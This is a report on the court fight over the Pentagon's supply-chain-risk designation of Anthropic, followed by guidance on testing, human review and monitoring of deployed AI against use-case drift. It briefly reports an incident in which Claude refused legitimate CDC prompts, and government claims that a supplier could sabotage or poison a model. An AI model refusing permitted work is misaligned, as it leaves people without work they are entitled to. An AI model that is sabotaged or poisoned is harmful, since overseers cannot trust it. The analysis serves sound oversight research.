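Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that Congress meant covert acts, and that openly insisting on a contract term is not one. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote while negotiating with Anthropic. In it, he warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin found nothing to support this, and noted that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it. She concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising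 it in public and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes their reasoning on speech. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI throughout 2024 and 2025 without penalty, and the Pentagon acted only when the contract talks broke down. The majority therefore found that the Pentagon acted because of Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than its speech. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the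 action.

The courts could reach different conclusions about the statutes without contradicting each other, since § 4713 covers sabotage by "any person", while § 3252 requires an "adversary". Their views on motive are harder to reconcile because both courts considered the same events. Anthropic gave its final refusal of the contract term in a public statement, so the timing fits either explanation. Lin had other evidence of retaliation, including the complaint in the memo that Anthropic was becoming "increasingly hostile" in the press.

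Both rulings have critics. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words suggested a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk.

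On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, since it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the § 4713 designation stands despite Lin's ruling on the other designation. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was ready to control a weapon.

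### Reliability and values

Anthropic objected on grounds of both reliability and values. The reliability objections are those that a more dependable model would remove.

Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not currently reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. In a public statement, he described some uses as "simply outside the bounds of what today’s technology can safely and reliably do."

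Anthropic's objection to surveillance was only partly about reliability. It warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which a better model could fix. But it also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and a more reliable model would make that problem worse. Anthropic also told the court that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values", an objection that better test results would not resolve.

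Because Anthropic made both kinds of claim, the Pentagon had some reason to suspect that the company would still refuse after the technical problem was solved. Anthropic could have eased that suspicion by stating in advance which test results would lead it to lift the limit on weapons, but the emails and declarations that Lin quotes contain no such statement.

They also contain little evidence specific to weapons. Amodei wrote that the limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company based this view on training and testing. The government did not dispute that language models can make mistaken judgements, or that the risk rises when they act with little supervision. These risks support caution in general, but they do not show how often Claude would pick the wrong target. Neither side published test results for Claude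 in an autonomous weapon.

A company's statement that its own product is not good enough deserves some weight, especially when the company could lose a large customer by repeating it. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. But it has a reputation for safety to protect, so the refusal partly served its interests. The claim needs regular retesting because it concerned the models of early 2026, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since.

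The Pentagon would need about 30,000 realistic trials without an error to be 95% confident that a weapon picks a wrong target less than once in 10,000 engagements. That is because a weapon with exactly that error rate would still have about a 5% chance of getting through that many trials without an error (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05).

### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." Behind the rhetoric is a serious argument that military commanders answer to elected leaders for the weapons they use, while a software company does not. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while the case continued. It was reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict" and considered the financial risk to one company relatively contained.

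A supplier's veto could also fail in practice. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That would be unworkable if missiles were minutes away. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits, and allowing exceptions makes a limit looser. But a commander who needed an exception would still have to reach someone at Anthropic in time.

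The government also cited a 2025 incident in which the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Claude Gov's monitoring cannot block prompts in this way. Still, the incident shows that a supplier's safeguards can interfere with legitimate government work. The difficulty grows with the number of suppliers, since a weapon with parts from ten companies could come with ten different sets of limits.

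The Pentagon's own rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The 2023 version does not ban these weapons, but it requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some defences against sudden attacks on bases and ships are exempt from these reviews if a person supervises them, and the deputy secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

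Testing a whole weapon in realistic conditions provides much better evidence of readiness than Anthropic could get from Claude alone. But the directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. A contract for "all lawful uses" would then cover whatever the new version allowed. The civilian safeguards for high-impact AI, which VA applied to its medical scribe, do not cover national security systems. Anthropic's clause would have been a check that the Pentagon could not waive by itself. That was its main value as a safeguard and the reason the Pentagon objected to it.

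Each side also made arguments in court that weakened its own position on readiness. In his memo, Michael called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and Claude a "black box". At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government conceded before Lin that Claude's technology is no riskier than that of other black-box models. If so, the government's warnings support Anthropic's argument for caution about putting any such model in charge of a weapon.

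Anthropic cited the Pentagon's extensive testing as evidence that the company could not easily hide a flaw in Claude. If the Pentagon's testers could catch such a flaw, they may also be able to judge for themselves whether Claude is ready. Neither side quite contradicts itself, though, because testing a model for sabotage is different from measuring how often it makes unintended errors.

### What the maker and the customer each know

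Anthropic knows how it trained Claude, what changed between versions, and which failures its own tests and other customers have revealed, while the Pentagon knows where it would use a weapon, what sensors the weapon would carry, and who or what else could stop a bad shot. This division is unusually sharp on military systems, where the Pentagon and outside cloud companies evaluate each new model with prompts that imitate real uses and compare its behaviour with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and only responds to feedback and requests.

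Suppose Anthropic knows that a model mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier in 2% of test images, and the Pentagon knows that a second sensor catches 95% of such mistakes. The weapon would then wrongly identify one ambulance in 1,000 (0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001). Neither side could calculate this alone. The figure assumes the two checks fail independently. If smoke confuses both the model and the sensor, the real rate could be 2% or higher, and only a test of the complete weapon in smoke would reveal that.

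Anthropic's warning was therefore a good reason to test before deployment, but it could not prove that a complete weapon would fail. The Pentagon's authority to choose its weapons is not evidence that they work either. The maker or the customer can refuse a sale alone, but they need information from both sides to soundly judge that the weapon is ready. The law could require them to share it, for example by requiring suppliers to submit a list of known failures for the review before a weapon is fielded.

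### Contract limits as a safeguard

Anthropic's limits had the same weakness as the code freeze that Lemkin declared on Replit, because the other party could ignore them. A contract has some advantages over a prompt, since the Pentagon has lawyers who read it and a supplier can sue over a breach. But Anthropic would first have to find out about the breach, probably from someone inside the Pentagon or one of its contractors.

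A customer can also take the same use to another supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safety layer reportedly included in that deal as "safety theater". He was criticising a rival and offered no test results in the passages Lin quotes, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. One company's refusal keeps its own model out of an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't stop the Pentagon from building the weapon with a replacement, which may be more or less reliable.

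Use-case drift is another problem for contract limits. Michael warned in his memo of "drift", meaning that Claude might degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. Lin found that deployed models do not change on their own, and that Anthropic cannot alter them remotely. This largely rules out a silent model update, but the way Claude is used can still drift. Suppose Claude starts by summarising drone footage and later begins to suggest targets, which an officer checks for ten minutes each. As the number of suggestions grows, the officer's checks shrink to five seconds. This may still count as human control under the contract, although the officer now adds very little. A limit based on how long officers spend on each target, or how many mistakes planted among Claude's suggestions they catch, would be harder to evade. But the Pentagon would have to collect those figures, and Anthropic would have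 to persuade it to share them.

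## How to assess whether a use exceeds what was tested

If an officer's checks on suggested targets shrink from ten minutes to five seconds, the organisation can notice only by comparing current practice with what it approved. That requires a written record of the approved practice, which VA did not have for the clinical use of its chatbots.

### Write the approved use down

Six items are usually enough for a later comparison. For the benefits office's chatbot, they might be:

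- Task: answer questions about opening hours, forms and deadlines from the office's leaflets.
- Inputs: typed questions in English.
- Users: trained front-desk clerks.
- Decision: what the clerk tells the claimant.
- Cost of an error: usually a second visit, at worst a missed deadline.
- Checks: a clerk reads every answer before passing it on.

The office should attach its test results to this list, along with the model version and settings it tested.

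Automated driving offers a model for such a record. Engineers define an "operational design domain" for each system, which is the term SAE International, an engineering standards body, uses for the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. A system designed for motorways in dry daylight may perform excellently there, but that is not evidence of how it would perform in snow. When conditions fall outside the domain, the system has to hand control back to the driver or bring the car to a safe stop, depending on its level of automation.

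The analogy is limited because a car can often detect rain or darkness with its own sensors, but a chatbot receives only text. That text usually doesn't show who will read the answer, what they will decide or whether anyone will check it first. People therefore have to do most of the monitoring for uses that go beyond what was tested.

Someone also has to be responsible for the record. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. A trigger could be that more than 5% of requests concern a topic outside the list. Many tools have no such record because staff can open them in a browser without any formal decision to deploy them, as *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* observes of clinical documentation. An organisation that discovers such a tool has to base the record on how staff already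 use it, and treat all those uses as untested.

### Compare it with actual use

The quickest way to learn what people do with a chatbot is to read a random sample of recent requests. In a sample of 100, a use that makes up 5% of requests has a 99% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.95^100). A use that makes up 0.5% has only a 39% chance, so asking staff is also worthwhile.

Not every difference calls for a new test. The average harm from one use is roughly

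error rate × share of errors that nobody catches × cost of an uncaught error

A change in use matters if it could raise the error rate, the share of errors that go uncaught, or the harm errors cause. New tasks and inputs can raise the error rate, so the organisation has to test the system's accuracy again. New users or weaker checks can let more errors through, so the organisation has to test the reviewers rather than the model. Using the system for a more serious decision makes errors more harmful. The organisation may not need new data in that case, but the old results may no longer be good enough.

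Using a model at a cheaper setting than the one tested can also invalidate the test. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on a strict measure of consistency at maximum reasoning effort and 35.3% at low effort.

Changes in use are easiest to overlook when the output looks much the same. FINOS gives the example of a model fine-tuned to draft marketing emails that staff later use for legal advice. Both tasks produce confident paragraphs, but a marketing email that sells badly does little harm, while bad legal advice can lead a client to break the law.

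### Why success on a similar task is weak evidence

Managers often approve a new use because the system did well on something similar, but success on one task may not carry over to another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents at the company completed technical tasks without human help. From August 1 to October 18, 2026, they succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). At those rates, a team that tested its agents only on monitoring and then gave them serving code would see three out of four tasks fail. The gap is too large to ignore, even though these are estimates from everyday work rather than a controlled test, and the tasks may also differ in difficulty for people.

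Success can also vary between nearly identical questions. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names or layout but keep the logic. Each model answered every prompt six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often it would get all four prompts in a family right four times each, or 16 out of 16.

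The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. If each try had failed independently 3% of the time, they would have scored about 61% (0.97^16). They did better because their errors were concentrated on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on every try. Asking a chatbot the same question five times can therefore show that its answer is stable without showing that it is right.

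The pattern within families is more relevant to drift. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, depending on the model, it failed on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three on all six tries. Someone who had tested only those three would have had good reason to expect the fourth to work.

People are also poor judges of which tasks are easy for a model. On the original prompts, the human participants were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy, were among the tasks where the models were least accurate. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. If a manager approves a new use because it looks simpler than the old one, the model may actually be less accurate at it.

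These figures are not error rates for office work. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model had failed, and they gave the models no tools. About 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. On text alone, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on the stricter measure. The evidence is stronger for how unevenly errors are distributed than for how many an office should expect.

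### How many test cases are enough

Suppose an organisation tests 300 representative cases of a new use and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 1%, which would mean about 500 errors in 50,000 uses. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this bound.

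| Errors found in 300 cases | 95% upper bound on error rate | Errors in 50,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 500 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 800 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 1,300 |
| 10 | 5.6% | 2,800 |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. But the bound also depends on assumptions that real tests often violate. If the 300 letters in a test come from ten standard templates, and the model handles all letters from one template alike, the organisation has in effect tested ten cases, and the upper bound rises to 26%.

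An average can also hide a higher error rate in a small group. If 30 of the 300 cases were in Spanish and no errors were found, the upper bound on the error rate for Spanish speakers is still 9.5%. And if graders notice only 70% of errors, finding none in all 300 cases is compatible with a true error rate of about 1.4%.

"Representative" means drawn from the requests people will make, including badly worded ones and ones the system should decline. A random sample of real requests is much better for this than a list the project team writes.

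### What error rate to accept

The tolerable error rate depends on what an uncaught error costs. Suppose an AI summary saves $4 of staff time, and the organisation is willing to lose an average of $1 of that to errors. If an uncaught error costs $20, the organisation can accept an error in 5% of summaries, and 60 test cases without an error are enough to support that rate. If the summaries start to be used for a decision where an uncaught error costs $2,000, the tolerable rate drops to 0.05%, which takes about 6,000 error-free cases to support. The 300-case test is more than large enough for the first use but far too small for the second, although the model and its summaries are the same.

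Most organisations cannot grade 6,000 cases, but they can keep a person in charge of the serious decisions or make errors easier to reverse, for example by giving people a quick appeal. Some losses, such as a family's home, are hard to value in money, and the people who bear them are usually not the ones who save the staff time.

An AI's mistakes should be compared with those of the process it would replace. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that auditors found omissions in six of 50 AI drafts. Six doctors had written 36 notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those notes (58%) omitted the same item. The auditors took this as a sign that the missing details were not very important. Someone who had read only the AI drafts would have attributed the six omissions to the software.

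The same caution applies to *Humanity's First Exam*. Individual participants answered 90.8% of the final original prompts correctly, several points below the best models' single-try scores, even though the researchers had removed prompts that fewer than three out of four people could solve.

In a blind comparison of the two processes, like the one between a public chatbot and a helpline, at least two experts should grade each case, because people often disagree. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 graders of programming work used the same rubric and still showed almost no agreement. An organisation also needs about 1,100 cases for each process to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% error rate from a 2% one, though a few hundred are enough to reveal a system that is much worse than the staff.

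### How often people catch AI errors

Many approved uses depend on a person to catch the model's mistakes, but in most of the recent experiments, people missed a large share of those mistakes.

Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from imaginary patients, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained planted inaccuracies or harmful omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to properly fix each faulty draft. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reported that all but one doctor sent at least one reply with an error.

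Training doesn't seem to stop people from being misled by AI errors. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the errors lowered scores only on those three cases, the drop on them was about 23 percentage points.

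A run of good answers may make people less careful, and this is when drift occurs. In an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% even among the most experienced.

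Other evidence is more favourable to human review. *For the record* cites a finding that review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But misheard words often produce obvious nonsense, whereas a language model's errors usually read smoothly. In the emergency department study, five of six doctors removed the one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied, and the doctor who left it in was the least experienced. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's report and the notes of doctors who did not. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but weaker evidence about rare errors, which would hardly change the overall pattern of the notes.

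It is hard to know whether people do better or worse outside experiments. Doctors may take more care when the patient is real. But the experimenters planted errors in 22% to 50% of cases, and reviewers who see one error a month have less reason to stay alert.

The way an AI's output is presented also affects how accurate its users are. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), when fact-checkers saw only an AI assistant's search results and evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on items where the AI was right and did not change significantly where it was wrong. Formats that included the AI's verdict encouraged people to over-rely on it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings on 72 doctors who saw ChatGPT's recommendations. Those who were also shown ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation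 by three other models scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone.

Another model can also act as a reviewer, but models are weak at catching omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and all seven they missed were deletions of information. Litvak did not count false alarms. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested methods for finding omissions in clinical notes. In one of the better methods, the model listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note. This caught 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

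An organisation can measure how many errors its own reviewers miss by planting 40 known errors among ordinary drafts and counting how many the reviewers catch. It then removes the rest before anyone acts on them. If the reviewers catch 12, they miss 70%, and that is the figure to use when estimating harm.

### When a new use makes the user a provider

In the European Union, a change of use can also change who is legally responsible. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. A system's "intended purpose" is the use the provider intends for it, including the context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. It is somewhat like a legal version of the approved use.

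The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications, decide on public benefits or assess credit. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The article explicitly covers general-purpose AI systems, so it can apply to an office chatbot. The deployer then takes on the provider's duties, such as managing risks, keeping technical documentation, designing for human oversight and, before using the system, assessing whether it conforms to the Act.

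The original provider normally has to cooperate and give the new provider the information it needs. But it doesn't have to hand over documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer could then be legally required to document a model it can't inspect, so it has a strong practical reason to read the supplier's terms first.

It is less clear when a change of use begins. If one recruiter pastes a CV into the system against company policy, the company could reasonably argue that it has not changed the system's purpose. The argument gets much weaker once managers know about the practice or give staff a standard prompt for it. Some systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task are exempt, but systems that profile people never are.

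These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Duties for the uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, now start on December 2, 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. In the United States, federal agencies have their own test for high-impact AI in OMB's M-25-21.

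### The cost of waiting for better evidence

Strict testing delays benefits, which in medicine could be large. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people in the US each year. If an AI system could prevent 1% of these cases, a year of unnecessary testing would result in more than 5,000 avoidable deaths or permanent disabilities. An organisation that requires proof of safety for the AI but not for its existing process will also tend to keep that process even when the AI is better.

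This objection is strongest against tests that are slow or set a standard no human process meets. It is weaker against testing itself, because the benefits depend on the accuracy that the test measures. For example, *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate.

Suppose an office handles 50,000 cases a year with a 4% error rate. A good AI system would cut the rate to 2%, so delaying the launch for a three-month test would allow 250 errors that the system could have prevented. A bad system would raise the rate to 8%, so launching immediately would cause 2,000 extra errors if nobody noticed for a year. Testing first is therefore worth it if the chance that the system is bad is above 11%, since 0.11 × 2,000 ≈ 0.89 × 250. The chance could easily be higher than that for a use unlike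 anything the office has tested. It is probably lower if the office has tested the system on the same kind of letters and only the district is new, so the office can launch and keep monitoring the results.

Many tests also take days rather than months. Grading 300 cases at ten minutes each takes 50 hours. Staged pilots can shorten the wait further by letting some people benefit while the evidence comes in. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a more cautious approach, in which researchers tested their system on real patients' cases but kept it out of live care because they did not consider language models ready for safe deployment. They want tests in live care to follow if the systems meet safety standards.

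### From summarising letters to ranking job applicants

Imagine a city council in Ireland that approved a chatbot for summarising letters from residents. It tested the chatbot on 300 letters and found errors in three summaries. A year later, hiring managers are pasting in 40 CVs at a time and asking the chatbot for the best five applicants.

| | Approved use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise a letter | Rank 40 applicants |
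| Inputs | One letter | 40 CVs and a job advert |
| Users | Trained caseworkers | Hiring managers |
| Decision | How to reply | Whom to interview |
| Cost of an error | A second letter | A lost job, possibly unlawful discrimination |
| Checks | The caseworker reads the letter | The manager reads the top five CVs |

Every item has changed. The old test may be evidence that the chatbot can extract facts from a document, but not that it can choose between people. A caseworker can check a summary against the letter, but there is no document with the correct ranking to check against. The check has also become much weaker than it looks, because if the chatbot wrongly rejects a strong applicant, the mistake is in one of the 35 CVs that nobody reads.

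The manager's final say adds little protection against bias. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study by Wilson and Caliskan in which models that screened CVs favoured white-associated names in 85% of cases. It also cites an experiment in which people chose evenly between groups without AI but followed a racially biased AI's preferences up to 90% of the time. In a study for the European Commission (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

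The council should stop the rankings while it decides whether they are worth testing. A proper test would have to cover at least four things:

- Facts: whether the chatbot invents or overlooks qualifications in the CVs.
- Stability: whether the top five stay the same when someone shuffles the CVs or asks again. The council should also add a weak applicant to the pile, since Valkanova (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, examined how an irrelevant extra candidate can sway a model's choice.
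- Bias: whether the result changes when only the name does. The council should also try CVs that a chatbot has rewritten, because *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) raises the concern that models favour text in their own style.
- Merit: whether the chatbot picks the people whom experienced recruiters would pick. Two panels should rank the same CVs separately, because if they share only three of their top five, it makes little sense to demand four from the chatbot.

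For the bias test, suppose the council runs 300 CVs twice with different names, and the outcome changes for 30 of them. If names made no systematic difference, about half of those changes should favour each group, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would be about 1 in 700. If the council finds a 24 to 6 split, it should not use the chatbot for ranking. It also shouldn't ask the chatbot whether to use AI in hiring, because *BiasLab* found that models' answers uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring.

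If the council adopts the ranking officially, it would very likely become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 and take on the duties that start in December 2027. Laws against discrimination in hiring already apply. The council could more easily justify a narrower use, in which the chatbot quotes the passage in each CV that mentions a required licence and a person opens every CV where it found none. That is closer to the work the council tested and may qualify for the Act's exemption, but the council would still have to test how often the chatbot attributes a licence to someone who doesn't have one.

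Reading 40 CVs for one job, at five minutes each, takes a little over three hours. A council that fills ten jobs a year would save about 33 hours by ranking the CVs automatically, which is probably less time than the tests would take. With 1,000 vacancies a year, it would save more than 3,000 hours, and the tests could be worth running.

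## What monitoring reveals and what it misses

A council that regularly sorted a sample of chatbot requests by task would probably have found the CV rankings within weeks. Monitoring is any measurement of a system after people start using it. The broadest account of how organisations do it is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's AI centre held three workshops in April and May 2025 for more than 200 people from agencies, companies and universities. Rao, Keller and colleagues sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from 87 papers into six categories. The examples in the last column apply these categories to the imaginary benefits office.

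| Category | NIST's question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Are the deadlines it gives correct? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Does it answer within a few seconds? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output of high quality? | Do clerks still read the answers? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Can someone trick it into revealing a claimant's details? |
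| Compliance | Does it follow rules and directives? | Do clerks use it only for approved topics? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do eligible families still claim what they are owed? |

Workshop participants agreed that monitoring is necessary, but Rao and colleagues describe validated methods for it as "nascent". One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." The document lists difficulties but does not test any method. It has no category for use-case drift; the closest are human factors and compliance. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop statements than of the papers, so research may be lagging behind practitioners' concerns.

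### Logs and the mix of tasks

Prompt logs are the most direct evidence of use-case drift. Suppose 5% of prompts to a hospital's general-purpose chat tool are clinical when the hospital approves it for office work, and 20% are clinical a year later. To detect this change, someone has to sort a random sample of prompts by task and compare the shares with those at approval.

Lenders have long used a statistic called the population stability index to check whether today's loan applicants resemble the ones behind their scoring model. It works equally well for prompts:

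index = sum over categories of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Clinical prompts contribute (0.20 − 0.05) × ln(0.20/0.05) ≈ 0.208, and all other prompts contribute (0.80 − 0.95) × ln(0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.026. The total is about 0.23.

The fourfold rise in clinical prompts scores 0.23, and whether that triggers an alarm depends on which rule the hospital follows. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the usual levels in lending: below 0.1 is no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 is a small change, and anything higher is substantial. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for medical AI, treats anything above 0.2 as significant.

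Neither rule accounts for sample size. If the hospital sorts 100 prompts from each period into 20 equally common categories, chance alone produces an average index of roughly 0.4. With 10,000 prompts from each period and only two categories, chance would rarely push the index above 0.001. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) therefore proposes treating the index as a statistical test with a known rate of false alarms.

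The index also doesn't account for how serious each category is. If clinical prompts rise from 0.1% to 1% of the total, the index is only 0.02, although a hospital with 10,000 prompts a month would go from 10 clinical prompts to 100. The index responds much more when a category that barely existed at approval becomes common, and a rise from 0.01% to 5% gives 0.31. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* warns lenders that one rare category can dominate the index and cause false alarms, but a hospital monitoring use-case drift needs to be alerted to a new category. For the most serious categories, a plain count is better, with a rule such as reading every prompt in the category if there are more than ten in a month.

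Monitoring should always compare the current mix of prompts with the mix at approval. If clinical prompts grow by one percentage point a month for 15 months, month-to-month comparisons never give an index above about 0.002, and the hospital would miss the whole change.

Sorting errors also distort the result. If the sorting software catches 90% of clinical prompts and wrongly labels 3% of the others as clinical, the measured share rises from about 7% to 20%, and the index is 0.15 instead of 0.23. Someone should check a few hundred labels by hand before anyone relies on the trend.

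Logs also raise a privacy problem, because prompts can contain patients' details and show what an employee did not know. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to review logs without invading users' privacy, and Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and activity details can identify a user even without a name. The index can be calculated from totals alone, so software can sort each prompt inside the system and pass on only the counts. Totals for a clinic with two nurses could still identify one of them, so the hospital should report only on larger groups. After an alarm, though, someone has to read the prompts. The hospital should decide beforehand who may do so, and rule out using prompts in performance reviews, because staff who expect a manager to read their questions have good reason to ask them on their own phones.

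### Grading a sample of outputs

A log records what people ask for, but someone has to grade the answers to know whether they are right. Such an audit can detect a rise in errors whatever the cause, including a new kind of input, an unannounced model update or an outdated leaflet.

Suppose an office grades 50 random answers a day. Normally 1% are wrong, an average of 0.5 errors a day, and the office wants to know quickly if the rate reaches 3%, or 1.5 errors a day. Two errors in one day are weak evidence of a rise, so the office keeps a running score, known as a cumulative sum. Each day it adds the number of errors and subtracts a reference value of 0.91, which comes from (1.5 − 0.5) / ln(1.5/0.5). The office resets the score to zero whenever it falls below zero, and investigates if it passes 5.

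For example, if the daily error counts are 2, 1, 3, 0, 2, 2, 1 and 2, the score rises from zero to 5.72 and triggers the alarm on the eighth day. On average, an error rate of 3% raises the score by 0.59 a day, and detection takes roughly nine days. If the chatbot gives 1,000 answers a day, people will have received about 180 extra wrong answers by then. An office that grades only ten answers a day would wait about nine weeks for the alarm.

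A lower threshold detects problems faster but causes more false alarms. With a threshold of 5 and a steady error rate of 1%, false alarms come about once every 2,000 working days, or eight years. With a threshold of 3, detection takes about six days, and false alarms come about every 200 working days. That rate is tolerable for one chatbot, but an agency that monitors 100 systems this way would have a false alarm about every two working days, and its staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously.

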